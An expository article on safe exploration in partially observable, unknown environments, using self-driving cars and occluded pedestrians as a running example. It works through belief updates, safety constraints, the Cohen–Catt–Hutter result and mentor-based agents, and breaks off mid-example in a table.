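# Safe exploration in partly visible, unknown environments: autonomous driving and the verification of safety online

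## What does it mean to explore safely when much of the world is hidden?

Safe exploration means acting in an environment one does not fully know without causing irreversible harm. It is a problem in both reinforcement learning and robotics. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program or robot that chooses actions) improves by trying actions and receiving rewards. In robotics, a machine often has to move before it can see all of its surroundings. Self-driving cars face this problem on ordinary streets, where parked vehicles, hedges and corners hide part of the road from their sensors. Engineers call this occlusion.

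A car is driving at 10 metres per second (36 km/h) along a residential street. A child may be hidden behind a van parked at the kerb ahead, and the car has to choose its speed before it knows whether the child is there. The car takes half a second to react and then slows by 5 metres per second every second, so it travels 5 metres before the brakes act and another 10 before it stops. If a child steps out when the car is 8 metres away, the car hits the child at about 8.4 metres per second. At half the initial speed, the car needs only 5 metres to stop, so it stops in time.

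These figures are invented, but a crash in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026 was similar. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a driverless car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, was travelling at 17 mph (7.6 metres per second) in a 25 mph school zone when a 9-year-old came out between two vehicles in a queue. The car braked but still struck her, and she reported minor injuries. Waymo said the car was travelling below 6 mph at contact, in a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026). NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, gives a different account of the obstruction in *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), where the child ran from behind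 a double-parked SUV. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been appropriately cautious so near a school at drop-off time, which depends largely on how it drove before it could see her.

### Two senses of exploration

In reinforcement learning, exploration means trial and error. An agent that does not yet know what its actions do must sometimes take one that does not look best, to find out what happens. A common method is to pick an action at random with some small probability. If a learning car made one decision at each of 10,000 vans and chose at random 1% of the time, it would make about 100 random choices, and some of those would be to accelerate. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) attributes unsafe behaviour in learning agents to the fact that they discover an action's effect by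 executing it. A car that learns this way could discover that accelerating was dangerous only by hitting a child.

In robotics, exploring usually means moving into unseen space to gain information. *Planning for robotic exploration based on forward simulation* (2015) describes such a robot as choosing each movement while keeping track of what it does not know. The car at the van explores in this sense when it edges towards the centre line to see more, even if its policy has been fixed for years. The view improves as the car gets closer, but getting closer also makes a sudden step by the child more dangerous.

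Either activity can lead into a trap, a state from which the agent cannot recover. Conventional reinforcement learning mostly assumes that traps don't exist. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) point out that its algorithms rely on ergodicity, the assumption that any state can be reached from any other under some policy. This assumption holds in a simulator that can be reset, but not on a street.

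### States, observations and beliefs

The standard model for an agent that can see everything relevant is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set $S$ of states, a set $A$ of actions, a transition function $P(s' \mid s,a)$ giving the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward $R(s,a)$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on what came earlier. A policy $\pi$ assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. The usual aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward

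$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and less than 1, makes later rewards count for less.

In the van example, a state would record the car's position and speed, and where the child is, if there is one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Scene Decomposition for Navigating Complex Urban Environments* (Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2019) models road junctions this way. The car chooses among four accelerations, from fairly hard braking at −4 m/s² to speeding up at 2 m/s², and the state has an extra value for a road user who is not there but might arrive.

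Of course the car does not see the state. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, adds a set $Z$ of observations and a probability $O(z \mid s)$ of receiving observation $z$ in state $s$. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought techniques for such problems into artificial intelligence from operations research. A policy now has to work from the whole history of actions and observations. The agent can compress that history into a belief $b$, which gives each state a probability. After action $a$ and observation $z$ the new belief is

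$$b'(s') = \eta \, O(z \mid s') \sum_{s \in S} P(s' \mid s,a)\, b(s),$$

where $\eta$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The sum predicts where things have moved, and the factor $O(z \mid s')$ then weighs each possibility by how well it fits the observation.

Suppose the car starts with a probability of 0.1 that a child is behind the van, and suppose that a child there would stand still for the moment, so that the prediction step changes nothing. The car edges out until the space behind the van comes into view, and its detector reports nobody. The simulated sensor of Bouton and colleagues has a false-negative rate of 0.1 and a false-positive rate of 0.1. With those rates,

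$$b'(\text{child}) = \frac{0.1 \times 0.1}{0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.01}{0.82} \approx 0.012.$$

A report of "nobody" after one clear look cuts the probability that a child is there from 1 in 10 to about 1 in 82. If the car had stayed in its lane with the van still blocking the view, the same report would have left the probability at 1 in 10. A hidden child cannot trigger the detector, so the report has probability 0.9 whether or not the child is there.

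Even a clear observation also becomes outdated. Bouton and colleagues trained five neural networks to do the belief update and tested them on a scene in which a car passed behind an obstacle while the autonomous vehicle waited at a stop line. The estimated probability that some car was behind the obstacle rose over time because new road users appear at a constant rate in the training simulator.

Finding the best policy over all beliefs is generally intractable, so practical systems approximate it. The same junction planner scores each action by its average value over the belief, assuming the car will see everything from the next moment on. Because of that assumption, the method assigns no value to gathering information. Bouton and colleagues accept this because, they argue, driving towards the goal reveals the scene without any special effort. Their simulations support that for junctions,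 but the argument is weaker for the van, where driving past at full speed would also reveal the child, possibly too late to stop.

For some safety questions the exact probabilities do not matter. The belief support is the set of states with probability above zero, $\mathrm{supp}(b) = \{s : b(s) > 0\}$. If $B$ is the support before action $a$ and observation $z$, Carr and colleagues give the support afterwards as

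$$B' = \{s' \in S : P(s' \mid s,a) > 0 \text{ for some } s \in B, \text{ and } O(z \mid s') > 0\}.$$

At the van, the support contains "child" and "no child" both before and after the look, because a detector that sometimes misses people can never rule out a child. A perfect detector with a clear view would have removed "child". *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) uses the fact that if a policy can keep the agent safe with certainty from one belief, a policy can do so from every belief with the same support. If the aim is certain safety, a 1.2% chance of a child therefore requires the same care as a 50% chance.

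To maintain the support, the agent needs a complete list of what can happen, but it doesn't need probabilities. In a scene from *BeyondSight* (Papais, 2026), another vehicle completely hides a road user from SparseDrive, a planner that turns sensor data into a driving plan. SparseDrive drops the hidden road user from its representation of the scene and plans a path that crosses the one the road user then takes. This amounts to deleting from the support a state that no observation had ruled out.

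### Three kinds of ignorance

An environment's map, its dynamics or the other agents in it can be unknown, and a method that addresses one of these unknowns may not help with another.

When a car doesn't know the map, it doesn't know the fixed layout, such as whether a hedge, a driveway or a side road lies beyond the van. It can find out by looking, and if it sees a hedge, that knowledge stays valid.

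An agent that doesn't know the dynamics doesn't know what its own actions will do, such as how far the car will slide on wet leaves when it brakes. Looking helps only a little, and the car mostly has to brake to find out. In the formal model, the transition function $P$ is unknown. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) also treat $P$ as unknown in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, and they estimate the safety of each policy from repeated trial runs. They trained controllers for a humanoid robot and a small drone in simulation before moving them to the real machines, so any falls and crashes early in training did no physical damage.

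The other agents are the hardest to be certain about. *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) models something very like the van scene as a POMDP, with a car and a possible pedestrian near an occluding object. The car is uncertain whether the pedestrian exists, where they are and what they intend. Each hypothetical pedestrian also has behavioural parameters, including aggressiveness and the distance from the car at which they start to move. A clear view of a child standing on the kerb establishes that the child exists and where they are, but their intent remains uncertain because they could start running a second later.

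The modeller partly chooses where to draw these borders. Bouton and colleagues put the behaviour of other road users into the transition function, where the other car follows a fixed rule with random noise added to its acceleration. The belief then covers only what the sensors miss. Other researchers treat a driver's intentions as a hidden part of the state, which the car can infer from the driver's actions. The choice matters when the assumed behaviour is wrong. A car that treats aggressiveness as part of the state can raise its estimate after seeing a driver cut in, whereas a car with the behaviour fixed in $P$ keeps the same assumption at every update.

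### Three safety requirements

"Safe" can mean at least three things in this literature. Let $S_{\text{unsafe}}$ be the set of states to avoid, such as those in which the car touches a person, and let $H$ be the last time step considered.

- No violation ever: $\mathbb{P}(s_t \in S_{\text{unsafe}} \text{ for some } t \le H) = 0$.
- A violation with at most a stated probability $\delta$: $\mathbb{P}(s_t \in S_{\text{unsafe}} \text{ for some } t \le H) \le \delta$.
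- Average cost below a limit $\xi$: $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_{t=0}^{H} \gamma_c^t\, c(s_t,a_t)\big] \le \xi$, where $c$ assigns a cost to each unsafe event and $\gamma_c$ discounts later costs.

*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) mentions a similar division into hard, probabilistic and soft constraints. The average-cost version is one of the most popular in research. Wachi and colleagues say this is because the cost has the same mathematical form as the reward, so an algorithm can combine the two in a weighted sum and use existing methods.

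A policy can satisfy a limit on average cost and still cause collisions. Suppose a car passes every van at 10 metres per second, and a collision has a cost of 1 and everything else a cost of 0. If a child is behind the van one time in ten, and a child who is there steps out at the wrong moment one time in a hundred, the average cost is 0.001 per pass. The policy meets a limit of 0.002, but it fails a requirement that no violation ever occur, since any pass may end in a collision. Over 1,000 independent passes, the probability of at least one collision is $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or about 63%, even though the policy stays within its average limit. A stated probability also means little without the period it covers, because for a car that passes many vans a year, a one in a thousand risk per van is much greater than a one in a thousand risk per year.

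Even over a single pass, two policies can have the same average cost but different probabilities of breaking a safety rule. Let the cost be the number of time steps the car spends within half a metre of a pedestrian, without discounting. One policy comes that close on 1 pass in 100 and stays there for ten steps. Another comes that close on 10 passes in 100, for one step each. Both have an average cost of 0.1, but the second is ten times as likely to violate the distance rule. According to Wachi and colleagues, the probability of any violation is never larger than the expected number of unsafe steps. A designer can therefore enforce a probability limit by holding the expected number below the same figure. With a limit of 0.05, however, this would reject the first policy because its average cost is 0.1, even though it violates the rule on only 1 pass in 100. This is a form of conservatism,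 the loss of speed or usefulness from guarding against things that do not happen. Mestres and colleagues likewise note that a suitable cost limit can imply the probability limit, though the two are not equivalent.

When the safety requirement starts to apply also matters. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) requires constraints to hold with probability one even during training, which rules out learning from a first collision. Mestres and colleagues give a weaker guarantee. Their bound on how far a policy can violate its safety constraint holds throughout $K$ updates with probability at least $1 - K\bar\delta$. The designer chooses $\bar\delta$, and a smaller value requires more trial runs per update. With $\bar\delta = 0.001$, the bound holds throughout a hundred updates with probability at least 90%.

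In the van example, ruling out every violation means the car must pass every van as though a child were behind it, and even then the proof depends on an assumption about how fast a child can run. A probability limit lets the car drive faster but requires a credible estimate of how often children stand behind vans. Bouton and colleagues used a probability limit for their junctions. Before learning began, they computed the probability of reaching the goal safely for every action in each of about 23 million simplified states, and let the learner choose only among actions above a threshold. If no action meets the threshold, the car takes the safest one available, which may not be very safe. The computation also assumes that the car can see everyone, so hidden road users are accounted for only later, through the belief.

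Verification in advance means proving, before a system goes into use, that it will meet its safety requirement in every situation its model allows. Online verification means proving, while the system is operating, that its next planned action is safe under stated assumptions. This proof has to be finished in a fraction of a second and based on an incomplete view of the scene.

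## Can an agent learn an unknown world without risking disaster?

No learning rule can guarantee a good result in a wholly unknown world. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) shows why with the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which an agent must open one of two identical doors. One leads to the highest possible reward forever and the other to a trap.

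Suppose a rule opens the left door with probability $p$ and the right door otherwise. The agent survives with probability $p$ if the left door is the good one, and with probability $1-p$ if the right door is. The smaller of these numbers is never above one half, so no rule can guarantee survival with a probability above one half. Now suppose the agent can also stay outside for half the reward. It can be certain to survive by never opening a door, but then it never reaches the better room. To be certain of reaching that room, it would have to open the left door in one world and the right door in the other, but it cannot observe beforehand which world it is in.

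More computing power doesn't help with this. Every guarantee needs a further assumption. The most common is ergodicity, which means the agent can always get from any state to any other, so there are no traps.

### Assuming that every mistake can be undone

In an ergodic world, an agent can always get back to where it was, so it loses only time when it makes a mistake. If it makes 1,000 mistakes and needs 50 steps to recover from each, it loses 50,000 steps, or half a per cent of a lifetime of ten million steps. Trying everything is therefore a sensible way to learn. Many exploration algorithms do roughly that by favouring rarely visited states, as Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) point out in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*.

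Much of the theory still makes this assumption. Its usual measure is regret, the reward an agent loses compared with a reference policy. *The regret lower bound for communicating Markov Decision Processes* (Boone and Maillard, 2025) extends a limit on how low regret can go from "ergodic" to "communicating" problems. In that literature, "communicating" means what Moldovan and Abbeel call "ergodic", and "ergodic" means something stricter. Neither kind of problem contains a trap. Periodically resetting the agent to its starting state has much the same effect, since a trap then lasts only until the next reset.

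*REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) tests a learner with neither protection. A standard algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, had to steer a simulated point mass to a goal past an expanding region that pulls the mass in. With the benchmark's irreversibility setting at zero, the learner always reached the goal. At 0.25, the region absorbed the mass at a rate of 0.63 and the learner's success rate fell to 0.25. At 0.50, the absorption rate was 0.85 and the learner never succeeded. These figures come from eight random seeds on one simple task, so the sharp drop in performance matters more than the exact rates.

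Another response is to keep the traps but redefine success, so that the agent only has to do as well as possible from wherever it is now. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) proposed two definitions of this kind in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*. They noted that an agent that walks into an inescapable "hell" counts as optimal, because no policy could do better from there. This standard is dangerous, even though it looks very easy to meet.

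### The theorem of Cohen, Catt and Hutter

In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) consider the class $\mathcal{M}$ of all environments whose probabilities a computer program can calculate to any desired precision. What happens next may depend on the whole history of actions and observations, so the class includes worlds that have traps, change their rules over time or are only partly visible to the agent. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the environment never resets.

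The value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ after history $h_{<t}$ is

$$V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}^\pi_\nu\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k \,\Big|\, h_{<t}\Big], \qquad \Gamma_t=\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k,$$

where $\gamma_k$ is the weight given to the reward at step $k$. Dividing by $\Gamma_t$ puts values on a scale from 0 to 1, with 1 meaning the highest reward from now on. Let $V^*_\nu$ be the value of the best policy. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment in $\mathcal{M}$, the gap $V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t})$ goes to zero with probability 1. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of that gap over time goes to zero. A weakly optimal agent can go on making serious mistakes for ever, as long as they take up a vanishing share of its time.

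An agent can meet even the strong standard. Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy meets it when the discount function is computable, but Inq, an agent that explores at random times, meets it under geometric discounting.

The theorem requires one assumption, called No Heaven in the paper. In the true environment $\mu$, the agent's value must not approach 1, so no course of action brings near-maximal rewards forever. The agent may still receive maximal reward infinitely often.

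Most of the work is in a lemma named "Try Everything". Take any behaviour that a program could specify, such as accelerating hard for three seconds, and any recognisable situation that keeps recurring, such as facing a concrete wall. According to the lemma, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will carry out that behaviour in that situation infinitely often. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the agent does it $n-1$ times and then never again, although the situation keeps recurring.
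2. Define a second environment $\nu$ that is identical to $\mu$ until the agent does it for the $n$th time. From then on, every reward in $\nu$ is 1.
3. A program can compute $\nu$, so $\nu$ belongs to $\mathcal{M}$, and the agent must become optimal there too.
4. The agent never makes the $n$th attempt, so its experience in $\nu$ is the same as in $\mu$. By the No Heaven assumption, its value eventually stays below 1 by some margin.
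5. Yet at every recurrence in $\nu$ the agent could make the attempt and obtain a value of 1. The gap never closes, which contradicts step 3.

The agent must therefore make the $n$th attempt for every $n$. This completes the argument for behaviours that last one step. For longer behaviours, Cohen and colleagues apply the argument to the last step and use induction on the length, so an agent cannot escape the conclusion by always braking just before the wall.

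Let $E$ be an event such as the agent's destruction. Suppose a situation recurs infinitely often, and each time, following a certain behaviour for $k$ steps would cause $E$ with probability at least $\varepsilon$. By the lemma, the agent follows that behaviour infinitely often. After $n$ non-overlapping attempts, the probability that $E$ has still not happened is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. This bound goes to zero as $n$ grows. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, it is about 37% after 100 attempts and about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000.

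The fixed value of $\varepsilon$ matters because if the risk fell from one attempt to the next, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, …, the agent would survive all the attempts with probability one half. Under the theorem, a danger that fades in this way counts as inaccessible. For a strongly asymptotically optimal agent in an environment with No Heaven, any event $E$ either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. For a weakly optimal agent, $E$ either happens or stops being *regularly* accessible, meaning that the opportunities for it no longer take up a positive fraction of all time steps.

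So the theorem does not prove that the agent will be destroyed. Cohen and colleagues call an agent "incapacitated" if its destruction has become inaccessible, reasoning that any capable agent in the real world normally has the means to destroy itself. That label seems too strong in some cases, such as a test car with a speed limiter in a padded hall. The car can't destroy itself, but its engineers would probably call it safe. However, the people who added the padding and the limiter already knew what was dangerous.

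### Does the theorem apply to a car?

Eventual optimality is an odd requirement for a machine that can be destroyed. The agent must test every possibility, and it still meets the requirement if it ends up in a trap. Cohen and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and treat the result as a reason to give exploring agents a different goal. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, but an asymptotically optimal agent would have had to.

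The theorem does not apply to a car with strong prior knowledge. The proof works because the agent must take seriously the possibility that its thousandth crash into a wall will bring a very high reward. An engineer can leave that possibility out of the car's models, or fix the driving policy before the car goes on the road, and then the lemma fails. Cohen and colleagues claim their result only for agents that cannot rule out any computable environment in advance. They mention self-driving car crashes as a problem one could expect to fade as AI advances, unlike the problem they describe.

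But ruling out absurd worlds leaves the plausible ones. A car with a correct model of physics may still be unable to predict whether it can stop on the wet leaves ahead. Two plausible worlds are enough to recreate the problem of the doors. Prior knowledge protects the car only where that knowledge is true and covers the situation.

The theorem also concerns an infinite future. The proof doesn't limit how long the agent may wait between attempts, so the theorem doesn't bound the chance of a crash in a car's first ten years. The No Heaven assumption is the least troublesome premise, since few real situations offer near-perfect rewards forever. The known asymptotically optimal agents, including Inq, try everything even without this assumption.

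### An agent that stops exploring

A Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each possible world, updates those probabilities as it learns, and picks the actions with the highest expected value. Such an agent can decide that further exploration isn't worth the reward it would give up. Cohen and colleagues show this with an example that has two actions. Action 0 always gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 either never gives a reward, or gives none before some unknown time $i$ and a reward of 1 from then on. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to the case where action 1 never gives a reward and $\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$ to each $i = 0, 1, 2, \dots$, so the chance that action 1 gives a reward from the start is 1/4. The discount factor is 0.9.

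Always taking action 0 has a value of 0.5. Suppose the agent instead tries action 1 once at the start, and returns to action 0 if it gets nothing. With probability 1/4 it gets the full value of 1. Otherwise it loses one step's reward and has a value of $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$. The expected value is

$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.45 = 0.5875,$$

so exploring is better than not exploring.

Now suppose the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every $i$ up to 100, and the probability of "never" rises to 102/103. Another try is worth at most

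$$\tfrac{102}{103}\times 0.45 + \tfrac{1}{103}\times 1 \approx 0.455,$$

which is below 0.5. Taking action 0 teaches the agent nothing new about action 1, so the sum stays the same and the agent never tries again. If action 1 in fact starts paying at step 200, the agent earns half of what it could for the rest of its life.

An agent that avoids the theorem misses that reward. Hutter conjectured that AIXI, an idealised Bayesian agent that considers every computable environment, was weakly asymptotically optimal. Lattimore and Hutter report that Orseau later disproved this by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring.

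Stopping does not make the agent safe, though, because its safety depends entirely on the probabilities it starts with. Suppose the first try is instead fatal unless action 1 gives a reward from the start. If the agent assigns that reward a prior probability of 1/4, the try is worth 0.25 and the agent declines. If the prior is 0.6, the try is worth 0.6, so the agent takes it and accepts a 40% chance of death.

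### Exploring only where return is probable

Moldovan and Abbeel let the agent explore on condition that it can probably get home. The agent has a belief $b$ about the unknown dynamics $P$. It follows an outbound policy $\pi_o$ from a home state $s_0$ until someone recalls it at a random time, and then switches to a return policy $\pi_r$. The outbound policy is $\delta$-safe if some $\pi_r$ satisfies

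$$\mathbb{E}_{P\sim b}\big[\Pr(\text{return to } s_0 \mid P, \pi_o, \pi_r)\big] \ge \delta.$$

Here $\delta$ is a minimum probability of success, so higher is safer.

The same return policy must work for every $P$ the agent considers possible. Suppose two maps are equally likely, and the way back runs through an upper square on one and a lower square on the other. A way back certainly exists, but an agent that doesn't know which map is right could still fail to find it. This is the two-door problem again, and the definition correctly treats the trip as unsafe.

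Deciding whether any $\delta$-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore enforce a stricter condition that a computer can check. The agent plans with the average of the possible dynamics and subtracts a penalty wherever a transition is uncertain. Every policy that meets this condition is $\delta$-safe, but the condition also rules out some safe policies. In one of their small test worlds, the method treated a 20% risk of being stranded as 40%.

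In a test of the method, a simulated rover explored two square kilometres of Martian terrain for 15,000 steps. The rover could go down steep slopes but climb only gentle ones, so it could get trapped in a crater. The reduction in entropy measures how much uncertainty about the terrain the rover removed.

| Required probability of return | Reduction in entropy | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
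| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 s |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 s |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 s |
| None | 3,214 | 1.6 s |

The unconstrained rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A constrained rover learned more than four times as much with a requirement of 0.70 as with one of 0.98. A requirement of 1.0 was impossible to meet on this terrain. Even at 0.98, using the average dynamics without the uncertainty penalty did no better than having no constraint.

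Requiring an agent to be able to return suits a lone rover better than a car, because a car can hit a pedestrian and still be able to return. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) also found that an explorer needs both a limit on dangerous states and the ability to return. Its method gradually enlarges a set of states it has shown to be safe.

### Deferring to a mentor

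Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves all exploration to a mentor. At each step, Mentee estimates how much it would learn if the mentor chose the actions for a while. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. Otherwise, it takes the actions that look best under its current beliefs.

Mentee's probability of deferring to the mentor provably goes to zero, and in the long run its value is provably at least as high as the mentor's. Both results hold with probability 1. Mentee starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, so it can't keep deferring with more than some fixed probability, because it would then gain an infinite amount of information. Once the mentor has almost nothing left to teach it, Mentee can predict what the mentor's policy would earn, and it would switch to that policy if its own were worse. The proof assumes that the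 true environment and the mentor's true policy are both among those Mentee considers, and that rewards beyond some bounded horizon count for very little.

The mentor need not be optimal or recognise every dangerous action. Cohen and colleagues argue that a person may avoid some disastrous sequences of actions because they are complicated and unfamiliar, without recognising that they are disastrous. However, the mentor must not cause the disaster while in control. For a car, the mentor would be a competent driver, who can still make mistakes.

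In simulation, Mentee had to find rewards on a grid of 100 squares, each of which held a trap with probability 0.2. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee earned more on average over 20 runs than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps.

The guarantee is weaker than it sounds. Only Mentee's exploration is safe, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it may still generalise badly and destroy itself when acting on its own judgement. Mentee is also compared with a mentor who starts from the history Mentee has produced, so if Mentee has driven into a trap, the standard is what the mentor could achieve from inside it.

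### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) propose that an agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe over $T$ steps should come close to its mentor's. A trapped agent fails this standard. The agent's chance is the product of all the $\mu_t$, where $\mu_t$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at step $t$, given that none has happened before.

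An agent provably cannot, in general, learn an unknown world without risking disaster if it asks for help in only a vanishing fraction of steps. For example, suppose a million steps are spread evenly over 10,000 kinds of situation, each with its own right answer that reveals nothing about the others. An agent that asks about only a few hundred kinds has to guess in nearly every step, and with two possible actions it guesses wrong about half the time. Even if a wrong guess carries an average risk of disaster of only 1 in 40,000, roughly half a million wrong guesses leave the agent with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of survival, while a mentor who knew the answers would be certain to survive.

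Two further assumptions make the problem solvable. The mentor's policy must come from a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. And what is safe in one situation must be nearly as safe in a similar one:

$$\big|\mu_t(s,\pi^m(s)) - \mu_t(s,\pi^m(s'))\big| \le L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert,$$

where $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy and $L$ is some constant. If the mentor brakes on a wet road at 10 metres per second, braking should also be about right at 10.1. The agent runs an ordinary learning algorithm and checks how far the present situation is from those in which the mentor chose the action it is about to take. If the distance is above a threshold, it asks. The learning algorithm keeps mistakes rare, and the threshold limits the harm each one can do. As $T$ grows, the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor goes to zero, and so does the rate at which it asks.

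A car can avoid catastrophe by staying parked, so the 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues also considers reward. It compares the agent and the mentor as they travel separately from the same starting point. If the mentor opens the good door and the agent opens the other, every later step counts as a loss for the agent. Under the same kinds of assumption, the average loss per step and the rate at which the agent asks for help both go to zero, without resets and in a world that may contain traps. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee for infinitely many states.

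The guarantee requires the agent to ask many questions. The bound on their number grows roughly as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $n$ is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 questions with one dimension and about 530,000 with ten. Describing a street scene takes many more than ten dimensions. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm is not ready for practical use and suggest that starting with recorded data could reduce the number of questions considerably.

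This result also limits the agent to the mentor's level of ability, since the agent aims only to match the mentor. According to Plaut and colleagues, Kosoy (2019) showed that an agent can do better than the mentor, and approach optimal reward, if the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. That proof covers finite numbers of states and hypotheses about the world.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) builds caution into the rewards by giving novelty a negative value. The agent then maximises expected value almost all the time, and its mentors step in less and less often. The mentors need to know one safe action in the situation at hand, but they need not recognise every catastrophic one. The paper also proves a rate of convergence for the agent's performance, which work on an earlier pessimistic agent did not.

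These methods would be hard to apply to a car for two reasons. In the models of Plaut and colleagues, the mentor answers before the agent has to act, but a car keeps moving while it waits for a reply, perhaps at 10 metres per second. The 2025 guarantee also assumes that the agent sees the full state and can measure perfectly how unfamiliar it is. A parked van looks equally familiar whether or not a child is hidden behind it, so a car that judges familiarity only from its sensor readings would have no reason to ask the mentor for help.

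## How can a learner explore when its safety depends on things it cannot see?

An agent with no mentor to ask most often learns caution from its reward. The designer subtracts points for a collision and leaves the agent to work out how to avoid one. Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, notes that such methods usually produce a safer policy but are typically unsafe during training, especially in the first runs, when the policy is still random.

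### Learning from penalties

A fixed penalty is hard to choose, because one that is too small gets ignored and one that is too large can stop the agent from doing anything useful. Constrained reinforcement learning adjusts the penalty automatically. Let $J_R(\pi)$ be the expected reward of policy $\pi$, $J_C(\pi)$ its expected safety cost and $\xi$ the limit on that cost. The algorithm looks for

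$$\max_\pi \min_{\lambda\ge 0}\; J_R(\pi)-\lambda\big(J_C(\pi)-\xi\big),$$

where $\lambda$, a Lagrange multiplier, is the price of one unit of cost. After each batch of trips, the algorithm compares the average cost $\hat J_C$ with the limit and changes the price to $\max(0,\ \lambda+\eta(\hat J_C-\xi))$, where $\eta$ is a step size.

The penalty weight $\lambda$ rises only after the agent has exceeded the limit. Suppose that driving fast past a van earns 1 point more than driving slowly and causes a collision on 5 trips in 100, while the limit is 1 in 100. With a step size of $\eta=10$ and $\lambda$ starting at 0, each batch of 100 trips raises $\lambda$ by $10\times(0.05-0.01)=0.4$. Fast driving scores higher until $\lambda$ reaches 20, which takes 50 batches and 250 collisions. A larger step size or a higher starting $\lambda$ would shorten the process, but the agent would still have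 to learn from some collisions.

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Automated Vehicles via Online Reachability Analysis*, Wang and Althoff trained a simulated car on recorded German motorway traffic and penalized it for colliding or leaving the road. For the first third of training, the car almost always did one or the other.

Penalties work even less well when part of the state is hidden. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* includes a maze in which the agent is unsure of its position and loses 1,000 points if it steps on a trap. At one point the trained agent valued a step south at about 784 and a step west at about 733. South was much better from some of the squares it might have been on and dangerous from others. The agent went south twice and hit a trap. The learned value averaged over the possible squares, so the gain from some outweighed the penalty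 from the others.

Krasowski points out that these methods need no model of the world, so they are a reasonable choice where a violation would not be catastrophic.

### Growing a safe set

An agent can avoid learning from accidents if it only enters places it has already shown to be safe. Let $q(x)$ be the danger at state $x$, such as the steepness of the ground, and let $q_T$ be the highest acceptable value. The agent doesn't know $q$ but can measure it where it stands. It then proceeds as follows:

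1. It starts in a set $S_0$ that is known to be safe and in which it can remain.
2. It assumes that $q$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Without some assumption like this, measuring one place would reveal nothing about the next.
3. It fits a Gaussian process to its measurements. This is a statistical model that gives every state $x$ an estimate $\mu_t(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_t(x)$, which grows with distance from the measured points. The upper confidence bound is
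$$u_t(x)=\min\big(u_{t-1}(x),\ \mu_t(x)+\beta_t\,\sigma_t(x)\big),$$
where a larger $\beta_t$ means more caution.
4. It considers adding a state $x$ if some state $z$ in the present safe set satisfies $u_t(z)+L\,d(x,z)\le q_T$, where $d$ is distance.
5. It drops any candidate from which it might not be able to return, or which it cannot reach without risking a state outside the set.
6. It moves within the enlarged set to a place where a measurement would be informative, measures there and repeats the process.

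For example, an agent explores a row of six cells, one unit apart, with $L=1$ and $q_T=4$. It knows that cells 0 and 1 are safe. It measures 1.5 in cell 1 with a margin of 0.3, so its upper bound there is 1.8.

| Cell | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True danger, unknown to the agent | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.6 | 4.5 |
| Upper bound after measuring cell 1 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.8 | 4.8 | 5.8 |
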